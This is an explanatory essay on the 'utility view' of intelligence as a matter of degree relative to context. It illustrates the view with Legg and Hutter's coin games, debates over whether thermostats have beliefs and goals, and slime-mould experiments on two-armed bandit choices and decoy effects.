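# Is intelligence a matter of degree, measured by how well a system decides in its context?

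## The claim, its parts and its rivals

Intelligence is the everyday word for whatever enables a person, animal or machine to work out what to do and do it well. Psychologists have tested for it since the start of the twentieth century and computer scientists have spent decades trying to build it, but neither group has settled on a definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of them tie intelligence to some kind of success, but they differ on whether success is enough or whether a system must also learn, reason or understand to count as intelligent.

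On one view, a system's degree of intelligence depends only on how good its decisions are in the situation it faces, compared with other ways of making the same decisions. On this view, no line separates the intelligent from everything else. Economists use the word "utility" for a number that measures how good an outcome is by some stated standard, so this can be called the utility view.

Parts of the utility view appear in much earlier definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought the core of intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense". David Wechsler, who also designed tests, wrote of a person's ability to "deal effectively with the environment". John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, tied intelligence to achieving goals and thought that it came in "kinds and degrees". The AI researcher Pei Wang emphasised scarcity,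 holding that an intelligent system adapts "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". The utility view shares something with each of these definitions but doesn't require the wide range, so under it a system that decides very well in one narrow setting is highly intelligent in that setting.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth come close to the whole position in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the opening of their textbook. They write that intelligence is a matter of degree, that an agent is judged solely by how it acts, and that agents with the same effect in the world are equally good. They treat learning and flexibility as contributing to intelligent action, but don't suggest that a system without them has no intelligence. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who were studying how to coordinate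 many learning programs, gave a starker, mathematical version in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). They defined the "intelligence" of an action as the fraction of the alternative actions that would have brought lower utility. An action that beats nine of its ten alternatives scores 0.9, regardless of what kind of system performed it.

### Four claims that come apart

The utility view combines four claims: intelligence comes in degrees, it is relative to other ways of deciding, it is measured by utility, and it depends on context. These are easy to mistake for a single claim, but many people accept some and reject others.

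Rationality can be defined by utility without being a matter of degree. In decision theory, an agent's *expected* utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes of its choices, weighted by their probabilities. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) gives the standard definition, on which an agent is rational if its way of choosing maximises that average. An agent that falls just short of the maximum fails to meet the definition, as does one that falls far short.

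IQ is the reverse case, a scale that makes no reference to utility. Binet scored children by comparing their results with those of others of the same age, and a modern IQ score still places a person within a group whose average is 100. So IQ is graded and comparative, but it grades answers to test questions without requiring anyone to say what those answers are good for.

Others treat intelligence as a matter of degree and measure it by utility, but without comparing systems. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) argued that an IQ-style ranking would be hopeless for machines, since some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the machines being compared change with every advance in technology. They wanted a score that does not depend on how other agents perform. Their objection to ranking systems against a population is fair, but it has less force against the utility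 view, which compares a system with other ways of deciding in the same situation, such as choosing at random, which does not improve as technology advances.

The remaining claim concerns context, and Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend it most firmly, in *Extended Intelligence*. They describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. One has to get from his Manhattan hotel to the Metropolitan Museum. He takes wrong turns and doubles back, but the street grid limits how lost he can get, and he arrives. Another makes the trip with a notebook of directions and does much better. The third has lost his phone on a hike in the woods, where there is no grid to help him, and cannot find his car. Because the men perform differently despite having the same illness, Barack and Jaegle attribute intelligence to an agent together with its context, never to the agent alone.

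They also conclude that intelligence is "incommensurable among agents", but this rules out only comparison across different tasks and ways of life. They still call the man more intelligent with his notebook than without it, because he succeeds more often. The utility view doesn't need the broader comparisons if it keeps to one context at a time, and it shouldn't make them. Much talk of AI progress does make them, by assuming that all intelligent beings fit on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), call this assumption the "linear model". It treats intelligence as a matter of degree without regard to context.

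### Relative to a rival, or relative to an audience

The word "relative" can also be used in a quite different sense. In *What is intelligent life?*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that intelligence exists only relative to human expectations. People have a rough model of how problems get solved. When an animal or a machine achieves something the model did not predict, they are surprised and call it intelligent. Once they understand how it works, the surprise fades and they stop calling it intelligent. Chess, for example, stopped counting as a mark of true intelligence after computers beat the grandmasters. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real, but only for an observer in the right place.

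This is a plausible account of how people use the word, but a poor guide to what a comparison means on the utility view. A runner's lead is relative to the other runners, but it doesn't depend on the spectators. Some of the essay's own examples are more like the runner's lead than the rainbow. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it after the prey has gone out of sight. This discovery astonished people, but, as Desmond and Haslam admit, it did not change what the spiders had been doing. Their ground squirrel looks stupid when it freezes in front of cars. Freezing works against a predator that hunts by spotting movement, but fails against a car. The two environments can explain the difference without any reference to an observer.

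Observers still affect the answer, because somebody has to choose the standard of utility and the rival to compare with. People who make different choices will get different answers, but if they agree on those choices, how easily they are impressed makes no difference. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly in what "appears a priori (to observers)" to be an immense search space. Their definition shows how readily the two senses blend, since it depends on both what the system can find and how large the search space looks to observers.

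### The Two Coins Game

A coin game from *Universal Intelligence* illustrates the measure. Somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle a player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a wrong one wins nothing, and the game repeats. Legg and Hutter call the player the agent, which means anything that receives inputs and selects actions, whether or not it has a mind. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets its inputs and rewards from, in this case the coins and the person tossing them. Utility is the number of dollars won, either one or zero, so expected utility per round equals the chance of guessing right.

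With fair coins one head comes up half the time, and none and two a quarter of the time each. Always guessing "one" therefore wins 1/2 of the rounds, and no policy does better. A player who picks among the three guesses at random wins 1/3. That random player can serve as the baseline, the alternative way of deciding against which one judges a system. The normalised score then says how much of the available improvement over the baseline a system has captured:

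score = (system's utility − baseline's utility) / (best attainable utility − baseline's utility)

The baseline scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds (0.9 × 0.9), exactly one head in 18%, and none in 1%. Random guessing still wins a third of rounds.

| Player | Wins with fair coins | Score | Wins with biased coins | Score |
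|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Always guesses "one head" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
| Always guesses "two heads" | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.81 | 1 |

The "one head" player went from perfect to worse than mindless because someone changed the coins, though nothing inside the player changed. This is the context claim in its simplest form. Many people will feel that it is wrong, because surely the intelligent player is the one who would notice the change. Legg and Hutter make that remark themselves.

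The utility view is compatible with this if the context is widened. Suppose a player guesses "one" for ten rounds while keeping count, sees two heads again and again, and switches to "two" for the next ninety. It can expect to win about 75 of the hundred rounds, for a score of 0.87. With fair coins, the same player would see no reason to switch and would score 1. Its average over both games is 0.93, while the fixed rules average 0.34 and 0.25. Noticing a pattern improves the score when there is a pattern to notice and time to use it, so counting would not have helped in a game that ended after ten rounds.

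Which of two agents does better can depend on how long they are measured. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that spends eighty rounds exploring, at 0.2 a round, before it finds a way to earn 1.0. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. "Context" therefore has to include the length of the game as well as the environment, the goal, the information available and the resources allowed, though whether resources belong in the measure at all is disputed.

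The score needs a baseline because raw utility can be high however well or badly a system decides. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every agent in it, including the random player, would get the maximum raw utility. The normalised score would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That seems right, because an agent can't decide well or badly when its decisions make no difference to the reward.

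The score also depends on the formula. In the biased game, Wolpert and Tumer's fraction, applied to expected winnings, gives guessing "one" a middling 1/2, because "one" beats "none" and loses to "two". The normalised score for the same guess is negative, because it takes account of how much better the right guess would have been.

### Lucky fools and unlucky sages

So far the measure has been expected winnings, not what a player happened to win. Another of Legg and Hutter's games shows why. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" If the player answers "Yes", the player gets the note; if "No", the questioner keeps it. He then does the same with the next note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player has learned to answer "Yes". But on the thirteenth "Yes", the questioner pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who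 hadn't spotted the pattern might survive by answering "No", and so do better than the sensible one.

Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by whether one chooses the action most likely to succeed, given what one knows. If they judged by results instead, the dim player would count as the more intelligent of the two, which hardly anyone would accept.

The sensible player comes out well on average only if the average covers all the questioners the player might be facing, given twelve rounds of evidence. Most of those would go on handing out money. The actual questioner's plan is already fixed, so for someone who knew it, "Yes" in round 13 would mean certain death, and the expected result would be exactly as bad as the actual one. Likewise, with the biased coins, it is fair to hold a player to the best attainable 0.81 once the tosses have revealed the bias, but not on the first round, before the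 player has seen any.

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) sets out the standard theory, in which the probabilities that go into the average, like the utility function, are the agent's own. That is too lenient for a measure of intelligence. A player who had watched a thousand tosses of the biased coins and was still convinced that one head was about to turn up would count as choosing perfectly, as long as the choice fitted that belief. The utility view needs to use the probabilities that the available information supports. This requires a rule for deciding what information supports, and Legg and Hutter's proposal, to favour the simplest hypothesis that fits, is only one candidate. The need for such a rule is a weakness, because a measure that was supposed to assess only decisions now also depends on a standard of good reasoning.

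### Two rival views

On the process view, intelligence depends on how a system reaches its decisions as well as on how good they are. The engineer Ricardo Gudwin, whom Legg and Hutter discuss, held that testing a system requires examining its structures and algorithms as well as its behaviour. Suppose two players both guess "two heads" every round in the biased game, one because she has counted a thousand tosses and the other because he likes the number two. They score the same, but the process view counts the first as more intelligent. A defender of the utility view will answer that the first player would adjust if the coins changed and the second would not, so the difference in process is a difference in utility over more contexts. Legg and Hutter are blunter, and do not care what an agent looks like on the inside. The defender's answer does not cover the harder case of two systems that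 would decide alike in every context but still differ inside.

A different objection, the threshold view, is that a system must have some further property, usually learning or understanding, before it counts as intelligent at all. Most of the dictionaries in Legg and Hutter's collection mention one or the other, and the AI researcher Roger Schank defined intelligence as "getting better over time". A decent argument for this view is that a test of what people can do today underrates someone with great capacity to learn and little schooling, and overrates someone who was merely drilled. On the threshold view, the player who always says "two heads" has no intelligence, even with the biased coins, where it scores a perfect 1 and the counting player scores only 0.87. On the utility view, that player has plenty of intelligence with the biased coins and a negative amount with fair coins.

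The threshold view and the utility view both allow degrees of intelligence and both set a minimum, but they disagree about how low it should be. A holder of the threshold view can accept any number of degrees above the threshold. The utility view requires a system to make decisions before anyone can score them. Barack and Jaegle grade even dismal performance, but they point out that a rock does not play tennis at all, so it cannot be graded as an extremely bad player.

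## The thermostat

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. It learns nothing and, as far as anyone can tell, understands nothing, so on the threshold view it has no intelligence. On the utility view it should get a score, because it selects actions with better or worse results. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about thermostats since the 1970s, mostly over whether they have beliefs and goals. Whether they have goals matters more for the utility view, because nobody can score a decision without saying what it was for.

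### Heating a room

Suppose a household wants its living room at 20 degrees and measures discomfort in degree-hours, so that a room two degrees too cold for three hours adds six. The figures here are invented. Over a mild week, discomfort comes to 100 degree-hours with no heating, 40 with a timer that runs the heating at the same hours every day, 10 with a thermostat, and 4 with a controller that also uses weather forecasts to start warming the room before a cold evening. The best attainable figure is 0, so with no heating as the baseline, the normalised score is the share of the 100 degree-hours that a device removes. The thermostat scores 0.90.

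A different baseline would change the scores but not the ranking. If the household already owned the timer and used it as the baseline, the thermostat would score 0.75 and the forecasting controller 0.90.

If a lamp beside the sensor is on for four hours every evening and warms the sensor by two degrees, the thermostat lets the room settle at about 18. That adds 56 degree-hours over the week (4 × 7 × 2). The forecasting controller reads the same sensor and makes the same mistake. The lamp doesn't affect the timer, which has no sensor.

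| Device (invented figures) | Discomfort | Score | Discomfort with lamp | Score with lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heating | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Timer | 40 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Thermostat | 10 | 0.90 | 66 | 0.34 |
| Forecasting controller | 4 | 0.96 | 60 | 0.40 |

The timer, previously the worst of the three devices, is now the best. The thermostat uses only one reading, but in most houses that reading is a good guide to the room's temperature. If one house in ten has a lamp in the wrong place, the thermostat still averages 0.84 across all the houses, and it scores higher than the timer until more than half of them have one. A more advanced controller might detect that the room seems to warm up at the same time every evening with the heating off, but an ordinary thermostat keeps no record that would show this pattern.

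A score of 0.90 is oddly high, because people who grant a thermostat some intelligence usually mean a tiny amount. Under the utility view, the score is tiny only in a wider context. If a household has a hundred jobs, and the thermostat does one at 0.90 and leaves the other 99 at the baseline, its average is 0.009. The thermostat is very good at heating a room, so "a little intelligence" is a fair description only of how well it runs a house, where it is nearly useless.

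### McCarthy's three beliefs

The best-known case for ascribing beliefs to thermostats is in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979). McCarthy describes a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. He also says it doesn't understand the concept "too cold", which belongs to the language of the people describing it.

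For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is *useful* when it helps someone to understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought ascribing beliefs to a thermostat was legitimate but only modestly useful. He admitted that people can understand thermostats perfectly well without doing so, and that he was partly trying to provoke those who thought all such talk was sloppy. The one advantage of ascribing beliefs is that the same three describe all thermostats, however they measure and represent temperature.

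McCarthy's own house gave him a better example. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. Describing the system in terms of believing and trying gave him a short list of faults to check. It also made clear that the system had no way to register that its attempt had failed.

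McCarthy set criteria for ascribing beliefs to a machine. In a good ascription, the beliefs are fairly consistent and change in response to what the machine observes, and the machine mostly does what it believes will achieve its goals. A good ascription also includes no more beliefs than the behaviour requires, so a stone gets none. Complexity is not one of the criteria. He pointed out that cars are more complex than thermostats, but it is hard to say what a car believes.

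### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He admitted he was asserting this without argument.

But Searle did argue for something close to it. A science of the mind has to distinguish minds from other things, and the difference must lie in the things themselves. Otherwise anyone could declare that hurricanes have minds and people don't. If the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then so do most of the other machines in the room, and "the mind is everywhere". He thought people speak metaphorically when they say a thermostat perceives things, and that they do so because tools extend their owners' purposes.

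Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English well, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all. But he held a version of the threshold view, in which a computer, like a car or an adding machine, has no understanding, rather than a small amount on the same scale as people.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him and that he had never claimed telephones and light switches have beliefs. He held that ascribing beliefs to a system is worthwhile only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system, as it sometimes is with thermostats. For example, an adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will correctly expect the furnace to shut off.

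McCarthy also compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Mathematicians include both because the number system works better with them, even though nobody needs a number system to count no things or one thing. McCarthy (1983) added that leaving out the easy cases of mental qualities would be like starting the numbers at two. In another draft from the same year, he rejected the "yes-or-no attitude towards mind" and preferred to ask about each mental quality separately.

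The comparison with numbers is a good answer to anyone who thinks it's pointless to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. But it doesn't settle the dispute with Searle, because the two men disagreed about whether the thermostat should get a zero, for no beliefs, or a one, and both are numbers.

Much of this matters less to the utility view than to McCarthy's. Whether a thermostat decides well doesn't depend on whether it has real beliefs, so its score of 0.90 would stand even if Searle were right about beliefs. His demand that the difference lie in the system itself is harder to dismiss, because the score depends on a goal that the household supplied.

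### Goals and observers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett included the observer in his account. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance predicts what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted sensibly on them. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which leaves open what it takes to have a goal. The AI researcher Rich Sutton used Dennett's idea to fill that gap.

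*Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, describes two people who think about the same thermostat differently. A resident of the house understands it best as having the goal of keeping a certain temperature, while a technician who has come to fix it does better to think about its mechanism. Sutton concluded that a goal lies in the relation between a system and an observer, and that a goal-seeking system is one more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. He returned to the example in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020).

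On this account, the resident and the technician can give different answers and both be right, which is what Searle objected to. Two people with the same information and the same task would find the same description useful, so the answer is not quite a matter of taste. But it seems to follow that a goal disappears once somebody knows the mechanism well enough.

McCarthy answered that worry by arguing that even someone with the complete listing of a program may be unable to observe its current state, and that simulating it might be a billion times too slow. Ascribing beliefs and goals to the program could still give a quick prediction of what it will do. That is a strong reason to keep talking about the goals of a complicated program, but a weak one for thermostats, whose mechanism anyone can learn in a few minutes.

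In the summary of a talk, Sutton (2023) later defined intelligence more narrowly, as the "domain-independent part" of the ability to achieve goals, and proposed treating a goal as maximising a number that the system receives from outside. A thermostat receives no such number, and everything it does is specific to heating. By this definition it would have little or no intelligence, however well it kept the room at 20 degrees.

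### The rock that stays put

If a goal depends partly on how somebody describes a system, it is hard to see why a rock shouldn't have one. We can set its utility to 1 when it stays put and 0 when it moves of its own accord, and the rock will always get the maximum. The same works for any system if we assign 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. Every system then decides perfectly by some standard, and a measure that gives them all a perfect score can't show which ones decide better.

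The normalised score is undefined for the rock, because a rock can do only one thing. It is also undefined for any agent whose decisions make no difference.

A thermostat whose switch has jammed in the off position is a harder case. A random choice between its two signals would be "off" half the time, so by the standard "keep the heating off", the jammed thermostat beats the baseline and scores a perfect 1. The working thermostat scores less than that for keeping the room warm.

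One solution is to fix the goal before looking at the behaviour. The household wants 20 degrees, and by that standard the jammed thermostat is no better than having no heating and scores 0, while the working one still scores 0.90. This goal is hardly arbitrary, because the thermostat's makers built it to hold a set temperature and the household chose the setting. But the score then measures how well the device serves somebody else's purpose, which is roughly Searle's view of tools in general. The method also works rather badly for systems with purposes of their own. Most cats would do poorly on a test of fetching sticks, but that would be little evidence of how intelligent they are.

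### What would it do if the wires were crossed?

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. This definition is narrower than Legg and Hutter's use of the word.

If an electrician connected the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake, the "on" signal would cool the room. A person at the controls would soon work out what had happened and swap the signals, but the thermostat would keep sending "on" as the room got colder. A test that requires this kind of adjustment rules out the trivial cases, the rock and the jammed thermostat, but it also rules out the working thermostat.

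The thermostat might still pass the test if its history counts. If "on" signals had always cooled houses, the manufacturer would have wired the device the other way round. But then the manufacturer and the thermostat pass the test together, and the engineers arguably deserve much of the credit for the 0.90. A controller that learned from experience which signal warmed the room would pass without their help. In practice, the test therefore comes close to requiring that a system can learn, which many holders of the threshold view also require.

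McCarthy had suggested a similar but less demanding test, which counts a machine's output as a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. If we treat the dial setting as the thermostat's intention, turning it from 20 to 16 while the room is at 18 switches the heating off, so the working thermostat passes and the jammed one fails. The two tests give different results for the thermostat because McCarthy's varies the goal while Kenton and colleagues vary the effects of the actions, and a thermostat responds only to changes in the goal.

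### Measuring a goal by its predictions

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned something like the intentional stance into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is based on how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The prediction makes actions that serve the goal more likely, but allows for mistakes. For a single decision with n options, measured in bits, it comes to this:

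goal-directedness = average of log₂(probability that the prediction gave to the actual choice) − log₂(1/n)

A thermostat has two options. If the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its choice every time, that choice has a predicted probability of 1, and the score is 0 − (−1), or one bit per decision. If the thermostat is faulty and makes the right choice only 90% of the time, the best prediction based on that goal scores about 0.53 bits. A heater with eight settings could score up to three bits. The rock scores zero because it has only one option.

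The measure can also compare two goals for the same system. With the lamp on, "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" predicts the thermostat better than "keep the room at 20 degrees". In a house without a lamp, the two goals lead to the same behaviour, so observation can't distinguish them. McCarthy compared finding the right beliefs for a machine to solving a cryptogram, where people almost never find two solutions unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message because its behaviour is simple enough to fit more than one goal.

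The jammed thermostat is still a problem, because "keep the heating off", if allowed as a goal, predicts every choice and gets the full bit. Random guessing is too weak a baseline. "The switch has jammed" predicts the behaviour just as well and is simpler, so McCarthy's preference for economical ascriptions would rule the goal out. Sutton's account would too, since it compares the goal with the mechanism rather than with random guessing. Both would still let most people who live with a working thermostat ascribe a goal to it, though perhaps not the technician.

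One could also first measure how well a system acquires things that help with almost any goal, such as energy or knowledge, and only then infer its goal by comparing it with other systems of similar ability. This prevents anyone from making a rock look intelligent by inventing a goal for it. But a thermostat acquires nothing, so it would score about zero even if it held a room at exactly 20 degrees for a century. Any measure that gives this result does not capture how well a system decides in its own context.

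### How little is too little?

In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines three nested levels of intelligence. ("Explorting" combines "exploration" and "exploitation".) Immediate intelligence is choosing the best actions now, given what an agent senses, its memories and its goals. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime. Full-spectrum intelligence adds much of the rest of what people can do, including self-awareness, imagining possible futures, having feelings, using language and living in a society. Each level is an ideal that real systems approximate more or less closely.

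The thermostat fits the lowest level surprisingly well. It senses and acts, and Rosenbloom allows an agent's goals to be implicit. Even the lamp doesn't count against it under this definition, because the thermostat still chooses the best action given what it senses. It has no cumulative intelligence, since nothing that happens to it changes how it responds. The forecasting controller is harder to place, because Rosenbloom's scheme sorts abilities better than it sorts machines. He lists the ability to project possible futures under full-spectrum intelligence, but a controller can use forecasts without learning, which belongs to the level below.

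Rosenbloom does set a minimum. An intelligent agent may roughly approximate one of the levels, but the approximation can't be so extreme that what is left is "too minimal". His definition includes no test for this, and the thermostat is the sort of case where we would want one.

The thermostat is easier to classify for those who define intelligence as the use of information to steer energy towards a goal. A bonfire may give out more heat than a boiler, but it burns the same whether or not anyone needs the heat. A thermostat responds to the temperature, so it counts as slightly intelligent. However, it adjusts only one thing, whereas even organisms without neurons adjust several at once.

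Western University's 2025 blog post *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* goes nearly as far. It allows that a system with only one function has some degree of intelligence if it performs that function "flexibly and adaptively", and it admits that this may be too deflationary to be useful. The condition is more demanding than it looks, though, since a thermostat that adjusts to the weather all winter still can't adjust to a lamp warming its sensor or a crossed wire.

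## A slime mould choosing between food sources

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that creeps over the forest floor and engulfs bacteria, fungi and decaying plants. It is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can spread over about 900 square centimetres. It has no brain or neurons. Unlike a thermostat, which responds only to the current temperature, a slime mould can make a next move that depends on what it has come across so far. Biologists have compared its choices with those that various other rules would have produced, which is the kind of comparison the utility view requires.

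### The two-armed bandit

A gambler in front of two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", doesn't know which pays out more. The only way to find out is to play both, but that means spending some coins on the worse machine. Researchers have tested people, pigeons, fish and bumblebees on versions of this problem. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) tested slime moulds on it in *Decision-making without a brain*.

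The researchers placed 0.025 grams of slime mould on a block of plain agar jelly between two arms. Each arm was a row of 31 one-millimetre sites, some containing oats and the rest blank. The first site on each arm always had oats, so that the slime mould would start exploring in both directions. It was big enough to cover both arms, so it never had to abandon one for lack of material. Up to 36 trials ran at a time, in the dark, for up to 48 hours, and a camera took a photograph every ten minutes. The researchers recorded the slime mould's choice as the arm whose far end it reached first.

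| Oat sites, poorer arm against richer arm | Layout | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 8 | Even | A large difference |
| 4 against 8 | Even or random | A standard bandit problem |
| 8 against 16 | Even or random | More food, same ratio |
| 11 against 16 | Even or random | A smaller difference |
| 8 against 8, with twice as much oat in total on one arm | Random | Rewards of different sizes |

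When the two arms were identical, the cells explored both equally. When one arm had 4 evenly spaced oat sites and the other had 8, the vast majority of cells reached the end of the richer arm first. In every treatment with unequal arms, including the last and hardest, significantly more cells did so than the half expected by chance.

The cells explored both arms before committing to one, rather than following the first food they found. They explored about seven sites on each arm when the food was evenly spaced, about eleven when 4 food sites on one arm and 8 on the other were placed at random, and about twelve when the rewards differed in size. In many of the random layouts, the poorer arm had more food at the start, so a cell that committed after two or three sites would often have chosen that arm.

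The normalised score applies easily to these results. If a cell chose the richer arm 80% of the time (an invented figure), it would score (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 against a random choice. That is slightly too low for the random layouts, because no rule could be right every time on the evidence available, and the best attainable accuracy is therefore below 1.

### Ten rules for picking an arm

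Reid and colleagues then asked what rule the cells were following. They wrote down ten candidate rules, each giving the probability that a cell will move right or left next.

| Rule | Next move |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | The same way as last time |
| Anti-autocorrelation | The opposite way |
| Most successes | The arm where the cell has found more food sites |
| Highest mean | The arm where a higher share of explored sites had food |
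| Relative successes | Either arm, in proportion to the number of food sites found there |
| Relative means | Either arm, in proportion to the share of explored sites that had food |
| Most likely | The arm that is probably richer, given the evidence |
| Probability matching | Either arm, with a probability equal to the chance that it is the richer |
| Chemotaxis | Towards food at the next site, detected chemically |
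| Gittins index | The arm with the higher index |

The first two rules don't depend on food. The last is provably optimal when the arms' yields don't change and there is no penalty for switching between them. It gives each arm an index that combines the food the arm is likely to yield with the value of what the cell could learn by exploring it. In the index, later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Using this rule requires a lot of calculation and a correct prior estimate of how likely different environments are.

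To compare the rules, the researchers calculated how probable each one made the moves that the cells actually made, allowing for some moves that broke the rule. "Relative successes" came out best. Its formula is short:

probability of going right = R / (R + L)

R and L are the numbers of food sites the cell has found on the right and left, each increased by one so that neither starts at zero. A cell that has found three sites on the right and one on the left goes right with probability 4/6, or 2/3.

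The rule's obvious flaw is that it counts successes and ignores failures. Suppose a cell explored ten sites on the right and found food at three, and explored two on the left and found food at both. The left looks much better, so "highest mean" would always go there. "Relative successes" would go right 4/7 of the time, because the cell found more food there in total. Even so, "relative successes" did well in simulations relative to the best achievable performance.

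It also suits an organism without a brain. A slime mould consists of many small units that pulse rhythmically. Units that touch food pulse faster and make their neighbours pulse faster too, which draws fluid towards the food. Each find can therefore strengthen the flow towards it without the cell storing a count. The "chemotaxis" model fitted the moves poorly, which is good evidence that the cells were responding to food they had already found, and not just following a chemical trail to the food ahead.

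The slime mould doesn't weigh evidence as the Gittins index does, which counts against it on the process view. This hardly matters on the utility view, because its results were nearly as good. The gap may be even smaller if the context includes the resources a system is allowed, since a single cell can't calculate a Gittins index.

Someone who holds the threshold view will want to know whether the slime mould learns. Reid and colleagues tested each cell only once, so no cell could improve between trials, and they attribute the rule's efficiency to evolution. Within a trial, though, cells changed their behaviour in response to what they had found.

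The evidence for learning in a stricter sense is mixed. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews experiments in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge containing quinine, which repels them, to reach food. Over five days they gradually stopped avoiding the quinine, but they still avoided caffeine, so they were not just tired or numb. In similar experiments with salt, one group of researchers found that slime moulds got used to it, while another found that they became more likely to avoid it.

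### Good rules in the wrong place

Slime moulds leave a trail of slime and tend to avoid areas that already have one. Reid describes how this helps them escape from a U-shaped trap between them and their food, because they don't keep searching the same dead end. In complicated mazes with long dead ends, the trail can be a handicap, because a slime mould that has taken a wrong turn has to go back over its own slime.

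Speed, too, helps in some situations and not in others. Dussutour and colleagues (2019) found that some slime moulds are consistently fast explorers and others consistently slow, and that the slow ones choose more accurately. The fast ones did better when there was one food source, and the slow ones when there were two. With a single source there is nothing to compare, so accuracy helps little and delay is a disadvantage. It would be odd to call either type more intelligent without saying how many food sources it faces.

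The length of the test also matters, as it did for Legg and Hutter's slow explorer. According to *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025), slime moulds trapped by light settle only gradually on the contraction pattern that moves their fluid most efficiently, and they escape at about the time they reach it. An experiment stopped before then would have shown only the less efficient patterns.

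### The useless third option

So far, utility has been the amount of food. But slime moulds also avoid light, which harms them, so they sometimes have to choose between more food and less light. Measuring utility then requires specifying how much extra food makes up for a given amount of light.

In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) offered slime moulds foods that differed in concentration and in whether they were lit, to test whether their preferences were consistent in two ways. Preferences are transitive if an organism that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives if adding C as an option doesn't change the preference between A and B. An organism that gives each food a fixed value and picks the food with the highest value will meet both conditions.

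The slime moulds met the first but not the second. In one test described by Discover magazine, slime moulds split about evenly between a 3% oat mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture in the light. When the researchers added a 1% mixture in the dark, which is plainly worse than the 3% mixture, the split became about 80% to 20% in favour of the 3%. Latty and Beekman tested both well-fed and starved slime moulds, and Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational* reports this shift in the starved ones.

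These results make it hard to infer an organism's utilities from its choices. The even split suggests that the two foods have equal utility, but the 80–20 split suggests that they don't, so no single pair of utilities fits both. We could give each food a different utility for each menu, but then almost any choice would count as the best one, as with the rock whose goal is to stay put.

The utility view can avoid this by using an outside standard, such as growth or survival. If the two foods are equally good for a slime mould, the shift is harmless. If one is better, the even split was already a mistake, and the decoy made it either better or worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 3% food in the dark is worth 10 units of growth and the 5% food in the light is worth 8. The even split yields 9 on average and the 80–20 split in favour of the 3% food yields 9.6, so the supposedly irrational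 shift is an improvement. If the two values were swapped, the shift would lower the average.

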